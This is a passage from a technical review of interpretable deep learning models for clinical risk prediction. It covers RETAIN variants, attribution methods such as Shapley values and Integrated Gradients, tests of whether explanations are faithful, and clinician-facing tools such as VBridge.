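Kwon and colleagues also averaged RetainEX's scores over the patients who developed heart failure, to check whether the highest-scoring codes made medical sense. Hypertension, coronary disease and obesity ranked high, as a cardiologist would expect. But bisoprolol, a heart disease drug, had the highest average score per occurrence, at 0.523. Carvedilol, a standard treatment for heart failure itself, also had a positive score.

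Presumably neither drug was causing heart failure. Doctors more likely prescribed them to patients who already had heart trouble, possibly including some whose heart failure nobody had coded yet. For Choi and colleagues' patient, the added drugs lowered the predicted risk, and the researchers took this to suggest that proper medication can help. But neither a rise nor a fall in predicted risk is evidence of a drug's effect. K, Thirukovalluru and Carlson (2025), in *Additive Large Language Models for Semi-Structured Text*, point out that a drug can raise a predicted risk of death because doctors give it to sicker patients, and may even be protective.

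Tests raise a similar problem. The highest-scoring procedure was prothrombin time, a measure of how fast blood clots, at 0.299 per occurrence. The insurance record shows only that someone ordered the test, not the result. At least part of that score may therefore reflect the suspicion that led a doctor to order the test, which is of limited use to that doctor.

This matters most when the record runs up to the diagnosis. *Developing deep learning-based strategies to predict the risk of hepatocellular carcinoma* uses RETAIN to predict liver cancer and reports an AUROC of about 0.95, which fell when the researchers hid the most recent records. They attribute the high accuracy to the long history that RETAIN can use. Another possible reason is that the last few months of records contain the investigations that led to the diagnosis.

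### I-RNN: a recurrent network without attention

*Interpretable Additive Recurrent Neural Networks For Multivariate Clinical Time Series* (Rahman, Chang and Rubin, 2021) presents I-RNN, a recurrent network that does not use attention. I-RNN keeps one running number for each measurement, such as heart rate or blood pressure. The researchers set all the recurrent weights that would connect different variables to zero, so the network updates the number for heart rate using only heart rate.

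Between measurements, each number fades towards a baseline:

ĥ = μ + (h − μ) e^(−γ)

Here h is the value computed at the last measurement, μ is the baseline, and γ grows with the time since that measurement. The network learns how quickly the influence of an old measurement fades for each variable. An old heart rate soon stops affecting the prediction, for example, while the influence of an old shock index (heart rate divided by systolic blood pressure) fades more slowly. The prediction in log-odds is then a weighted sum, y = Σ_d w_d ĥ_d + b, with one term for each variable d.

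Deleting a variable changes only that variable's term, as long as the designers also keep variables from mixing in μ and γ, a step that Rahman and colleagues treat as optional. The explanation is coarser than RETAIN's, though. For example, it gives the total current contribution of blood pressure but doesn't divide it among the individual readings.

The main test used six hours of data to predict when intensive care patients would need a major intervention to support their circulation, such as a transfusion or drugs to raise blood pressure.

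| Model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression on summary statistics | 0.797 |
| Boosted decision trees on summary statistics | 0.848 |
| GRU-D, an RNN that also models gaps between measurements | 0.860 |
| I-RNN | 0.862 |

On a second dataset, with 4,000 patients and death in hospital as the outcome, I-RNN scored 0.846 and the boosted trees 0.844. Rahman and colleagues conclude that readable networks need not be less accurate. But the comparison somewhat favors I-RNN, because they also limited the other RNNs to one hidden number per variable, and larger versions might have done better.

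The restriction also rules out some adjustments that clinicians want. The intensive care staff in Pittsburgh wanted a low coma score to count for less if the child was sedated, but a network that never combines variables cannot do this. Designers can add a combination by calculating it in advance, and the shock index is effectively one of these. However, they have to know beforehand which combinations matter.

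I-RNN also ignores which tests are missing, even though that information often improves accuracy. Rahman and colleagues want a model to respond to the patient's physiology, but how often staff order a test depends partly on how worried they are and on local habits. Leaving this information out avoids some of the problem with prothrombin time described above.

*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) describes an interface called AICare. Its network processes each variable in a separate channel, then uses attention to give each variable an importance score that changes over time.

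### Newer readable architectures

RETAIN is still a common point of comparison. *PyHealth 2.0* (2026), a software toolkit for clinical prediction, tests it on several public datasets. When predicting death using the intensive care dataset MIMIC-III, RETAIN had an AUROC of 0.55, an ordinary RNN had 0.58, and none of the six networks did much better than guessing. *Chain-of-Influence* (Li and Padman, 2025) reports an AUROC of 0.944 for RETAIN when predicting death using the newer MIMIC-IV. The choice of data and inputs seems to matter far more than the choice between these architectures.

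Li and Padman's network computes α and β much as RETAIN does, but adds transformer layers, which mix information from each visit with information from every other visit. It scored 0.950 on the same data. On the kidney disease data, which covered 1,422 patients, it scored 0.960 and RETAIN scored 0.930.

Because of this mixing, the derivation above no longer holds. Li and Padman still compute a contribution from α, β and the embedding, but their formula leaves out the transformer layers and the output weights, so the contributions do not add up to the prediction and their signs do not necessarily match the prediction's direction. They still carry some information about the model. Hiding the visit with the highest α changed the kidney prediction by an average of 0.42 in log-odds, compared with 0.08 for a visit with a low α.

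*TA-RNN-Medical-Hybrid* (Jafari, Zamanifar and Farhadi, 2026) keeps two levels of attention, one for visits and one for diseases, but builds each diagnosis's embedding from its written description and its place in SNOMED CT, a standard catalogue of medical concepts. Related diagnoses then start out with similar embeddings, which could help with rare diagnoses.

K and colleagues apply an additive design to text. Their system, CALM, uses a language model to score each section of an admission note, then averages the scores and adds a constant. Each score depends only on its own section, so editing the medical history doesn't change the score for the physical examination. With the largest language model they tried, CALM predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.862, compared with 0.874 when the same model read the whole note. A second version recovers some of the lost accuracy by adding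 a score for each pair of sections.

CALM does not show which sentence in a section mattered, but because its scores are exact, they can reveal faults in the model. For example, K and colleagues found that "Room air" and "Room air (RA)", which mean the same thing, received different scores.

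## Explaining a trained network and checking the explanation

RETAIN and the networks that followed it help only if designers choose them before training. Many hospitals already have a network that wasn't designed to be interpretable, or want to use whichever network predicts best. Researchers then have to explain the trained network, either by changing the patient's record and comparing predictions or by tracing the calculation back to its inputs. These methods often give different explanations for the same prediction, so designers also need ways to check them.

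### Occlusion

Occlusion removes one item from the record, runs the network again and uses the change in the prediction as that item's score. If deleting valve disease lowers the predicted risk from 25% to 13%, valve disease scores 12 percentage points. Scoring every item takes one extra run per item, or about 165 for the average patient in Choi and colleagues' data.

In *Clinical Intervention Prediction and Understanding using Deep Networks*, Suresh, Hunt and colleagues (2017) applied occlusion to an RNN that predicted whether intensive care staff would start or stop treatments such as mechanical ventilation. They replaced one feature at a time with random noise and measured how far the AUROC fell, which makes this a global explanation. Blood acidity, sodium, lactate, haemoglobin and potassium mattered most for both starting and stopping ventilation. Replacing one feature lowered the AUROC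 by up to 0.12 for starting and 0.30 for stopping.

Occlusion typically fails when several features carry the same information. The same RNN predicted when staff would stop vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) with an AUROC of 0.91, yet removing any single feature lowered this by less than 0.02. A likely reason is that the remaining features made up for whichever one was missing, since the network must have used something in the record to reach 0.91. Suresh and colleagues suggest a less likely explanation, that these decisions depend heavily on clinical judgement.

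Blanking out part of a continuous signal also requires choosing how much to remove and what to replace it with. Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby (2018), in *Techniques for visualizing LSTMs applied to electrocardiograms*, tried seven widths and three replacement values. In a test on handwritten digits, a narrow gap missed obviously important strokes, and a wide gap marked long irrelevant stretches as important.

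### Input gradients

A gradient measures how fast the output would change if one input changed slightly. Training already uses this kind of calculation for the weights, so software can compute the gradients for every input in a single backward pass through the network. Of the methods here, this one takes the least computation.

Gradients can mislead because they describe only the effect of tiny changes. Suppose a network predicts a 5% risk for any potassium level up to 5, with the risk rising steadily to 30% at a level of 6 and staying there at higher levels. For a patient with a level of 7, the gradient is zero, because a level of 7.01 would give the same risk. The display would show potassium as irrelevant even though it raises the predicted risk by 25 percentage points. Gradients also make little sense for diagnosis codes, which are either present or absent and can't change by a tiny amount.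 Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby found that gradients explained their network poorly.

Integrated Gradients fixes the potassium problem by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline record x⁰ to the patient's record x:

IG_i = (x_i − x_i⁰) × (average of ∂F/∂x_i along the line)

Here F is the network's output. With a baseline potassium of 4, the average gradient between 4 and 7 is 25/3 points per unit, and multiplying by the distance of 3 gives the full 25 points. The inputs' scores add up to the difference between the patient's prediction and the baseline's. The software typically computes the gradient at about 50 points along the line. Many of these points are impossible records, such as one with half a diagnosis of valve disease.

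### Learned masks

Instead of removing items one by one, a program can search for the smallest set of deletions that destroys the prediction. It gives every item a mask value m between 0 (deleted) and 1 (kept), then adjusts the mask by gradient descent while the network's weights stay fixed. Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby minimised

s(masked record) + λ₁ Σ (1 − m_t) + λ₂ Σ |m_{t+1} − m_t|

where s is the network's score for the correct class. The λ₁ term discourages unnecessary deletions. The λ₂ term keeps the mask smooth, because a jagged mask can lower the score by triggering some quirk of the network without removing any useful information. They ran 500 rounds of adjustment for each mask.

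*Interpreting a Recurrent Neural Network's Predictions of ICU Mortality Risk* (Ho, Aczon and colleagues, 2019) adapts the idea to an RNN that updates its estimate of a child's risk of death every hour in intensive care. Each mask value must be exactly 0 or 1, since multiplying "chest X-ray taken" by 0.5 has no clinical meaning. Gradient descent cannot handle values that jump from 0 to 1, so the program first takes up to 5,000 rounds to find a nearly binary mask, then searches for the best cut-offs.

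The result is a list of changes in the child's condition or treatment without which the predicted risk would fall to almost zero. It does not show how much each change mattered or which ones lowered the risk. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that deleting a different set of changes might have the same effect.

### Shapley values: an example with three features

With occlusion, the score for valve disease depends on what else is in the record. Shapley values, which come from game theory, deal with this by adding the items to an empty record in every possible order and averaging what each one contributes:

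φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

S is any group of items that excludes i, v(S) is the prediction when only the items in S are present, and n is the total number of items. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the items in S come before i.

The example below uses an invented patient with valve disease, an irregular heartbeat and a high level of NT-proBNP, the blood marker of heart strain. The network predicts a 25% risk of heart failure. These are its predictions for all the combinations:

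| Diagnoses in the record | NT-proBNP not done | NT-proBNP normal | NT-proBNP high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4% | 1% | 9% |
| Valve disease | 11% | 4% | 16% |
| Irregular heartbeat | 8% | 3% | 13% |
| Both | 17% | 8% | 25% |

Suppose that removing the test means recording it as not done. The three items can enter the record in six orders. The high test result comes first in two of them and raises the risk from 4% to 9%, or 5 points. It also adds 5 points when it follows only valve disease (11% to 16%) or only the irregular heartbeat (8% to 13%). In the remaining two orders, it comes last and adds 8 points. Its average contribution is (5 + 5 + 5 + 5 + 8 + 8)/6 = 6 points.

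In the same way, valve disease gets 9 points and the irregular heartbeat gets 6. The scores and the 4% for the empty record add up to exactly 25%. Occlusion would give scores of 12, 9 and 8, which total 29 points even though the rise is only 21, because it counts the combined effects more than once.

Exact scores require one prediction for each combination of items, so three items require eight predictions and 165 would require 2¹⁶⁵, a 50-digit number. KernelSHAP, a common version of SHAP, therefore runs the model on a sample of combinations and fits the scores to the resulting predictions. The usual sample size for an hourly record is 2NT + 2,048, where N is the number of features and T the number of hours. A two-day intensive care record with the 398 features in Ho and colleagues' data would need about 40,000 combinations.

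### "Test not done" and "test normal"

If removing the test means recording a normal result, the scores change even though the patient, the network and the prediction stay the same:

| Item | Compared with "not done" | Compared with "normal" |
|---|---|---|
| Starting risk | 4% | 1% |
| Valve disease | 9 | 7 |
| Irregular heartbeat | 6 | 5 |
| High NT-proBNP | 6 | 12 |
| Total | 25% | 25% |

The largest contribution is now the blood test instead of valve disease. The difference between the comparisons is even clearer for a patient with the same diagnoses and a normal result, whose predicted risk is 8%. The test scores −6 points compared with "not done" but zero compared with "normal", which would remove it from the display. Both scores are correct, but the first measures the effect of having a result at all, including any hint that a worried doctor ordered the test, while the second measures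 the effect of the value itself.

The choice of baseline often depends on how the data are stored. Suresh and colleagues' "physiological words" have a separate column for each range of a measurement, so a row of zeros means that nobody took the measurement. Ho and colleagues' RNN receives the change since the previous hour, so zero means no new measurement or no change. In the first hour, zero stands for the average child in intensive care, who is far from healthy. A display should therefore describe its baseline in words, for example "compared with a patient who has not had this test".

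### Contextual decomposition

Contextual decomposition scores how much a chosen visit, or group of visits, contributes to the network's prediction. It splits every intermediate number into β, the part due to the chosen visits, and γ, everything else. This β is unrelated to RETAIN's. After the last visit, the method multiplies β by the output weights to get the group's score. It works on an ordinary RNN without retraining. However, the network's multiplications and nonlinear functions mix the two parts, so the designers need a rule for dividing the result between β and γ, and a different rule would give different scores.

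AlSaad, Malluhi and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting patient-Specific risk prediction using contextual decomposition of BiLSTMs*, used contextual decomposition to explain predictions of which young children with breathing problems would have asthma at school age, using data on 11,071 children. They drew each child's visits as coloured squares on a timeline, and the diagnoses appeared when the user pointed at a square. For one child with 14 visits, no single visit had a high score, but visits 1 to 4, which included diagnoses of asthma, a congenital anomaly and a sleep disorder, had a high score together. The program found this group by scoring every run of consecutive visits, which is practical for tens of visits but would be slow for an hourly record.

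The most common top-scoring visit was an earlier one with a diagnosis of unspecified asthma and no other code, at 40% for one version of the network. To a large extent, the network was predicting asthma in children whom doctors had already diagnosed with it.

### Model inversion: constructing a high-risk patient

The methods so far start from a real patient. Model inversion, a name that also denotes a privacy attack that reconstructs training data, instead constructs an input to find out what the network responds to:

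1. Start from a neutral record, for example with every vital sign at its average.
2. Calculate the gradient of the chosen output S with respect to every value in the record, keeping the weights fixed.
3. Move each value slightly in the direction that raises the output: x ← x + η ∂S/∂x, where η is a small step size.
4. Repeat until the network gives the chosen output, such as a 90% risk, and display the record as a typical high-risk patient.

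Suresh and colleagues examined a convolutional network, which applies short filters along the hours of a patient's record. They constructed six hours of vital signs that raised the predicted probability that staff would start a treatment between six and ten hours later, then plotted them. Blood pressure dropped in the plot for vasopressors, which treat low blood pressure, and breathing rate fell in the plot for ventilation.

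They also plotted the ten real patients with the highest predictions, and those who would need ventilation were breathing faster than the lowest-scoring patients. Both patterns are medically plausible, since a patient may breathe fast while struggling and slow down when exhausted. But the network's AUROC for starting ventilation was only 0.62, so neither pattern reliably indicates who needs a ventilator. The AUROC for vasopressors was 0.77, and the real patients also had low systolic pressure.

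### Why a constructed patient can be impossible

The procedure optimizes only for a higher output, so nothing keeps the input values consistent with each other. Suresh and colleagues' data contain systolic, diastolic and mean blood pressure as separate variables, so gradient ascent could push the systolic pressure below the diastolic, which cannot happen in a living patient. The network would still return a probability. Suresh and colleagues warn that their constructed records may not be physiologically plausible.

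Making an altered heart tracing look realistic does not guarantee that it shows anything a cardiologist could recognise. *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (2019) describes unconstrained changes that leave square waves no heart would produce. Smoothing the changes removed the square waves, but the altered tracings then looked just like the originals, and the network still changed its diagnosis for 74% of those it had originally classified correctly. In an example from *ExECG* (2026), a toolkit for explaining such networks, altering a tracing raised the predicted probability of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, from 0.0005 to 0.77, but some of the added irregularity was not characteristic of the disease.

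In *Finding the DeepDream for Time Series*, Schlegel, Keim and Sutter (2024) keep values within a permitted range, penalise jumps between neighbouring time points and blur the series as they generate it. They also aim for a specified output instead of the highest possible one, and usually start from a real example close to the average for its class. Choosing a specified output affects how the result can be labelled on screen, because a record with the highest possible risk is an extreme case and it would be wrong to call it "typical". They tested the method on data from machine maintenance, not patients.

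Another solution is to search among compressed codes, which a second network, the decoder, turns into realistic signals. *Explaining Deep EEG Emotion Classifiers with Central Counterfactuals* (2026) does this for brain recordings and checks that the classifier's output still changes after decoding. Such constraints make the picture more believable, but part of what the clinician sees then comes from the decoder or the smoothing rather than the prediction model.

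### Medical sense is not faithfulness

Researchers often support an explanation by showing that it agrees with medical knowledge. Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby asked a cardiologist to help compare their results with medical theory. For heartbeats triggered by a pacemaker, the learned mask highlighted the narrow spike from the device, while occlusion highlighted the later downstroke of the heartbeat. The two researchers considered the mask better, partly because it matched what a cardiologist would use. But the network classified only 80.3% of heartbeats correctly, so its method differed from a cardiologist's, and it may have used the downstroke.

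*MIMIC-IF* (Meng, Trinh and colleagues, 2021) found that insurance type and marital status ranked high in importance in networks that predict death in hospital. These rankings make little physiological sense, but they could accurately describe the networks, and a hospital would want to know if they did. Researchers who choose the explanation method that produces the most sensible-looking results may hide such faults.

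### Checks for faithfulness

The most common check is to delete the top-ranked items and measure how much the prediction changes. Suppose deleting the three highest-scoring items lowers a predicted risk from 0.25 to 0.07. The drop of 0.18 is called comprehensiveness, and higher is better. If deleting everything except those three lowers the risk only to 0.22, the drop of 0.03 is called sufficiency, and lower is better. Researchers also need to delete three random items for comparison, because almost any deletion changes the prediction.

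Deletion requires a replacement value, so it has the same baseline problem as the explanations and may favour a method that uses the same baseline. A record with many deleted items may also be unlike anything in the training data. Meng and colleagues therefore deleted the top-ranked items from all 43,005 intensive care stays in their data and retrained the networks. Retraining removes the second problem, but a new network's accuracy shows which items carry information about the outcome, and the original network may have relied on others.

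Another check is to replace the trained weights with random numbers and explain the predictions for the same patients again. If an explanation hardly changes, it describes the patient's record rather than what the network learned. Some similarity between the two explanations is normal, however. For example, Ho and colleagues' masks can select only nonzero entries, and more than 94% of entries are zero, so the masks for two unrelated networks would still be somewhat similar.

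Researchers can also test an explanation method by planting a known cause in the data. AlSaad and colleagues added an artificial visit, with a made-up diagnosis code, to the record of every child who later had asthma and to no others. After they retrained the network, contextual decomposition gave this visit the highest score every time. When they added the visit equally often to both groups, so that it carried no information, it never ranked first. Mincu, Baur and colleagues (2020), in *Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records*, made 10,000 artificial series of ten measurements and added a wave to five of the measurements at the moment the outcome changed. Their explanations correctly identified the planted pattern from that moment on. These tests can expose a broken method, but a single clear signal is much easier to find than a cause spread over several visits and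 mixed with other illnesses.

Comparing methods is useful mainly when they disagree, because two methods can share the same fault. AlSaad and colleagues found that logistic regression also ranked their highest-scoring visit first for about 60% of children, and in its top three for about 90%. They took this as support for their scores. But the RNN had an AUROC of 0.83 and logistic regression 0.70, so the RNN must have been using something that logistic regression missed, and perfect agreement would have suggested that the scores missed it too.

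### Do attention weights explain a prediction?

Jain and Wallace argued in 2019 that attention weights do not explain a network's predictions. They tested RNNs that read text, with an attention weight for each word, and found that the weights agreed poorly with gradients and with the effect of leaving words out. They also kept each trained network fixed and usually found other attention weights, often very different from the originals, that gave nearly the same prediction. If two very different sets of weights lead to nearly the same prediction, it is hard to call either set the reason for it.

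In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the comparison with other methods but objected to the search for alternative attention weights. A network computes its attention weights from the text, using parameters it learned together with all its others. Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights by hand, separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation can be informative without being the only possible one.

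Wiegreffe and Pinter used hospital discharge summaries for two of their tests, one identifying patients with diabetes and the other telling chronic from acute anaemia. Replacing the attention weights with equal weights for every word lowered the F1 score for diabetes from 0.775 to 0.706, so attention did contribute (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and its best value is 1). Equal weights made almost no difference on two sets of news articles, and Wiegreffe and Pinter stopped using those sets because attention cannot explain much in a network that works about as well without it.

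They then trained new networks to match the original predictions while making the attention weights as different as possible. For diabetes, one network had very different attention weights but matched the original F1 score, and its predicted probabilities differed by an average of only 1.5 percentage points. So the alternative attention weights that Jain and Wallace described also exist in properly trained networks, though they are less extreme.

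In another test, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave various attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word without its context:

| Source of the weights | F1, diabetes | F1, anaemia |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| Learned by the simpler network | 0.699 | 0.920 |
| Original network | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| Network trained to have different weights | 0.503 | 0.932 |

The original weights were clearly more useful than the alternative ones for diabetes, which suggests that they reflect real information about which words matter. Both worked equally well for anaemia. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention can offer a plausible explanation, but that researchers who want the one faithful explanation of a prediction should be cautious.

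Some later work combines attention with gradients. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) cites a deletion test in which multiplying each attention weight by its gradient ranked words better than the weight alone. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) points out that both sides of the original dispute relied mainly on experiments, so their results may not apply to other kinds of network.

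### What the dispute means for RETAIN

RETAIN's contribution scores are easier to defend as explanations than raw attention weights, because they have a sign and add up to the prediction. Different attention weights would produce different scores.

But the dispute raises two problems that exact addition does not solve. The first is that retraining RETAIN from a different random start could produce a network with the same accuracy but different α and β. Each set of scores would be faithful to its own network, but for the same patient the cardiologist might see valve disease ranked first on Monday and hypertension ranked first after an update on Tuesday. Wiegreffe and Pinter's diabetes networks showed this kind of variation in patients without the disease. Designers can check for it by training several copies of the network and comparing the top three contributions for the same patients.

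The other problem is that deleting a code also changes the weights of the other codes, as in the aspirin example, and RETAIN's scores for the deleted code don't include this effect. RETAIN's scores could therefore do poorly on a deletion test even though they add up exactly.

### Recent tests on intensive care data

In the retraining test by Meng and colleagues, only one of the five networks supplied its attention weights directly as importance scores. The researchers removed more and more of the top-ranked items and measured how well this network still predicted death, so a lower average precision means a better explanation. Across all the steps, average precision had a mean of 0.669 for a random ranking, 0.533 for the network's attention and 0.465 for Integrated Gradients. Occlusion and sampled Shapley values did no better than random.

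*A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared six explanation methods without retraining the networks. Three networks each predicted death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes), giving nine network-task combinations, six of them with attention. The researchers scored each method by comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency) on about 1,000 patients per task. The times below are derived from their estimates for 137,778 patients.

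| Method | Better than random | Better than Integrated Gradients | Time per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weighted by gradients | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | about 0.07 s |
| Integrated Gradients | 9 of 9 | – | about 1 s |
| KernelSHAP | 9 of 9 | 2 of 9 | about 8 s |
| GIM, a gradient method designed for language models | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 | – |
| DeepLIFT, a faster relative of Integrated Gradients | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 | – |
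| LIME | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 | about 1.7 s |

Fan and colleagues call SHAP and LIME computationally infeasible because explaining every patient would take about 300 hours with SHAP and 64 with LIME. Those times are a problem for a clinical researcher who wants explanations for a whole population. A clinician viewing one patient would wait eight seconds for SHAP, which is annoying but possible, and the software could compute the scores overnight. The stronger argument against SHAP here is that Integrated Gradients was faster and usually more faithful.

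Fan and colleagues did not include plain attention weights among the six methods, so the good result for gradient-weighted attention does not show that plain weights are reliable. Some newer evidence supports plain weights, including Li and Padman's test of hiding visits with high and low α. *CVTA* (2026), about a network for irregular measurements, reports that setting the attention weights of the top three variables to zero raised the squared error by 0.0417. This confirms that the network uses those variables, but the ranking is only right if removing three lower-ranked variables raises the error less.

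The choice of network and task also affects these comparisons. Gradient-weighted attention did badly only with a transformer that predicted length of stay, and that transformer was right 24% of the time, compared with about 58% for the other two networks. For diabetic ketoacidosis, all three networks had F1 scores below 0.17, so each either missed most cases or raised mostly false alarms. Faithfulness scores from such networks may not hold for one accurate enough for a hospital to use, and designers would do better to repeat the deletion test on their own network and patients.

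## Connecting the explanation to the patient's record

A display that lists "mean heart rate, +0.12" may describe the model accurately but still be of little use to a clinician. A mean of 120 beats per minute over three hours could come from a steady 120, or from two hours at 140 and one at 80. A physician would treat these two patients differently, but the display would show the same feature and score for both. It also wouldn't show whether 120 is high for a child of the patient's age, or whether a loose sensor caused the drop to 80.

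VBridge links each score to the readings behind it, while ViSFA compares groups of patients with different outcomes. AICare draws the risk and the measurements on one chart and adds a summary written by a language model.

### VBridge: three problems with feature scores

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *VBridge*, worked with six clinicians from a children's hospital in Zhejiang, China, who had an average of 17 years of experience. All six gave hour-long interviews about an early mock-up, and three of them later tried a working prototype. The researchers identified three problems:

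- **Unfamiliar features.** The model receives summaries such as the mean, standard deviation and slope of the pulse during surgery. Clinicians rarely use the slope of a pulse, so they don't know what a high one means.
- **Missing context.** Clinicians normally decide from laboratory reports and monitor readings, but feature scores don't lead back to these. One participant estimated that finding the right records by hand would take 10 to 20 minutes.
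- **No comparison with similar patients.** A score doesn't show whether the value behind it is unusual.

Five models each predicted a different type of complication after heart surgery. The data covered 1,826 children who had surgery with a heart-lung machine, 456 of whom had complications.

The software creates the features by following the links between the hospital's data tables, for example from an operation to every pulse reading during it, and then applying a function such as the mean. It stores this path with the feature, so it can trace the mean back to the exact readings.

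### What a click does in VBridge

The main panel lists the features with their SHAP scores as bars, red for a higher risk and blue for a lower one.

| The clinician... | The screen shows... |
|---|---|
| chooses a comparison group, such as infants aged 28 days to 12 months | an arrow beside each value above or below that group's reference range |
| expands "in-surgery" and then "pulse" | separate scores for the mean, standard deviation and slope |
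| clicks a value | how it compares with the values of patients with and without complications |
| opens the records behind a feature | the original readings as a line chart, with the reference range shaded and a curve linking the chart to the feature |
| presses "explain" | orange shading over the periods that most affected the feature |
| asks what would happen if an abnormal value were normal | the new prediction and the feature's new score |

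Clinicians can also start from the record. A timeline shows how many readings each period contains and what share were abnormal. Selecting part of the timeline opens its readings, and pinning one highlights the features that depend on it.

SHAP scores can be summed, so VBridge can show one bar for a group of features. This shortens the list, but it can hide effects that cancel out. If the mean pulse adds 0.3 and its slope subtracts 0.3, the bar for pulse disappears even though the model used both.

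The reference ranges have a more serious problem. Cheng and colleagues define the range as the 95% confidence interval of the mean among patients without complications. This interval shows how precisely they know the mean, not where most patients fall. With 550 such patients and bell-shaped data, it would extend only 0.08 standard deviations on either side of the mean, and more than 90% of the patients without complications would count as abnormal. The software may have used a wider range, because many readings in the case studies appeared normal. A hospital would need to establish which range the software uses before showing the arrows.

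### What the orange shading means

An operation produces thousands of readings, so removing a few of them hardly changes the prediction. VBridge therefore measures the effect of occlusion on the feature rather than on the prediction, replacing one short stretch of the curve at a time with a straight line. It then shades the stretches that had an unusually large effect and pushed the feature away from the reference value.

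If the line is an ordinary least-squares fit, replacing the stretch with it doesn't change the curve's mean or overall slope. The method would then work for the standard deviation but find nothing for the mean or slope, so the designers would need a different line, such as one joining the ends of the stretch.

Even with a suitable line, the shading explains the feature and not the prediction, because the model never received the curve and could not have responded to one particular dip. A button labelled "explain" makes this easy to misunderstand.

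### Two infants after heart surgery

In the first case study, a clinician with 10 years of experience examined predictions for a two-month-old, which included a high risk of heart complications. As he expected, the length of the operation and the time on the heart-lung machine contributed most to this risk prediction. Setting either to a normal value did not noticeably change it.

He then looked at lactate, which rises when tissues lack oxygen. Its mean was high, and he wanted to know when the rise had started. He first guessed that the heart-lung machine had caused it. The pulse chart showed that the machine ran from about 3 pm to 5 pm, but lactate was already high at 3:11, so the rise must have started earlier. He found a sudden drop in pulse at about 2:30 and concluded that an emergency at that time was the likely cause.

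He could not have learned this from the SHAP score, which only identified lactate as important. The original readings let him test an explanation and reject it. However, when he pressed "explain" for the pulse, most of the shading covered the time on the machine, and he thought the model should also have considered the earlier drop. He took the shading to show which readings the model had used. He still judged the prediction trustworthy.

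In the second case study, a physician with 20 years of experience read the record of an 11-month-old before seeing the explanation. Oxygen, pulse and lactate seemed normal, and she expected no complications, but the model predicted a high risk of lung problems. Two of the largest contributions to this prediction came from blood measurements that she would not normally have considered. One was carboxyhaemoglobin, which doctors use to detect carbon monoxide poisoning. The other was the variation in red blood cell size, which she thought might indicate anaemia and a higher risk of infection. She then agreed with the model.

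Cheng and colleagues don't report whether either infant had a complication. In the second case, the explanation may therefore have corrected an experienced physician's oversight, or she may have abandoned a correct judgement because she could think of a medical reason for a wrong prediction.

The researchers also interviewed two more clinicians, who saw the case studies and tried the system. All four praised it, and two suggested that it could help junior doctors. But all four had taken part in the pilot study, so they were partly judging what they had asked for. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that starting from the prediction may encourage users to look only for evidence that supports it. They also found a pattern that looked like a cardiac arrest but came from a faulty sensor. A clinician could spot such a fault in the original readings, but not in a list of averages.

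### ViSFA: comparing whole groups of patients

VBridge explains one patient's prediction. Wang, Wang and Ma (2020) argue in *Interactive Visualization for Explaining Value-level Feature Attribution in Event Prediction with RNNs* that individual explanations can miss patterns that a network has learned from thousands of patients. Their system, ViSFA, summarises attributions separately for patients with different outcomes, such as those who died and those who survived. It also keeps the actual values, so it can show which doses of a drug mattered, not only that the drug did.

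The user first chooses a range of attention weights, such as the top 10%, and ViSFA hides all records outside it. A grid then ranks the features. Clicking a cell on the diagonal opens charts of one feature over time, with the two groups of patients side by side. Clicking any other cell shows a pair of features. Shaded bands show the spread of values at each time, and bars above them show how many patients contributed.

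Raw data of this kind are too irregular to show clear patterns, so ViSFA first draws samples of equal size from both groups and removes patients who don't resemble the others. A slider controls how many it removes. These steps make the charts much clearer, but the removed patients may be the ones for whom the network works differently, and a user who keeps moving the slider can make a weak pattern look strong.

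Wang and colleagues tried ViSFA on about 14,000 intensive care patients, using the first 48 hours of data to predict later death. Treatments ranked above laboratory tests, with drips, non-intravenous antibiotics and preventive drugs at the top. Patients who died had received more antibiotics throughout. The one domain scientist who took part found the charts informative and suggested that combining antibiotics might have caused resistance. A simpler explanation is that doctors give more antibiotics to sicker patients, as with the heart drugs in RetainEX's scores. Wang and colleagues warn that the patterns are correlations and don't show that antibiotics caused any deaths.

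The results also depended on the network. An RNN that processed the records in one direction gave weight to antibiotics throughout the 48 hours, whereas one that processed them in both directions concentrated almost all the weight in the last two time steps. The charts therefore show how one trained network weighs the records, which may not reflect the disease. The system also relies on attention weights, which have the weaknesses already described.

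ViSFA suits a developer, or a clinical researcher looking for questions to study. On a separate dataset of online students, its charts showed that only the first 180 of 285 days mattered much, and retraining the model on data from those days raised accuracy by 4%. A physician at the bedside would still need to know whether the patient fits the patterns its charts show.

### PatWay-Net: one curve for each measurement

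*A machine learning framework for interpretable predictions in patient pathways* (Zilker, Weinzierl and colleagues, 2024) presents a dashboard that predicts whether patients with symptoms of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, will be admitted to intensive care. The dashboard shows the patient's details and history, a short text on how urgent admission is, a chart of the most important measurements, and detailed plots for any selected measurement.

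The network, PatWay-Net, keeps the variables separate, much as I-RNN does, except for selected pairs. The plots can therefore show its calculations without a separate explanation method. For white blood cells, one plot shows how their effect on the prediction developed during the stay. Another shows the effect of each possible value given the patient's history, and a third shows the effect of a change since the last time step. PatWay-Net had an AUROC of 0.734, compared with 0.757 for a similar network that doesn't keep the variables separate and 0.684 for logistic regression.

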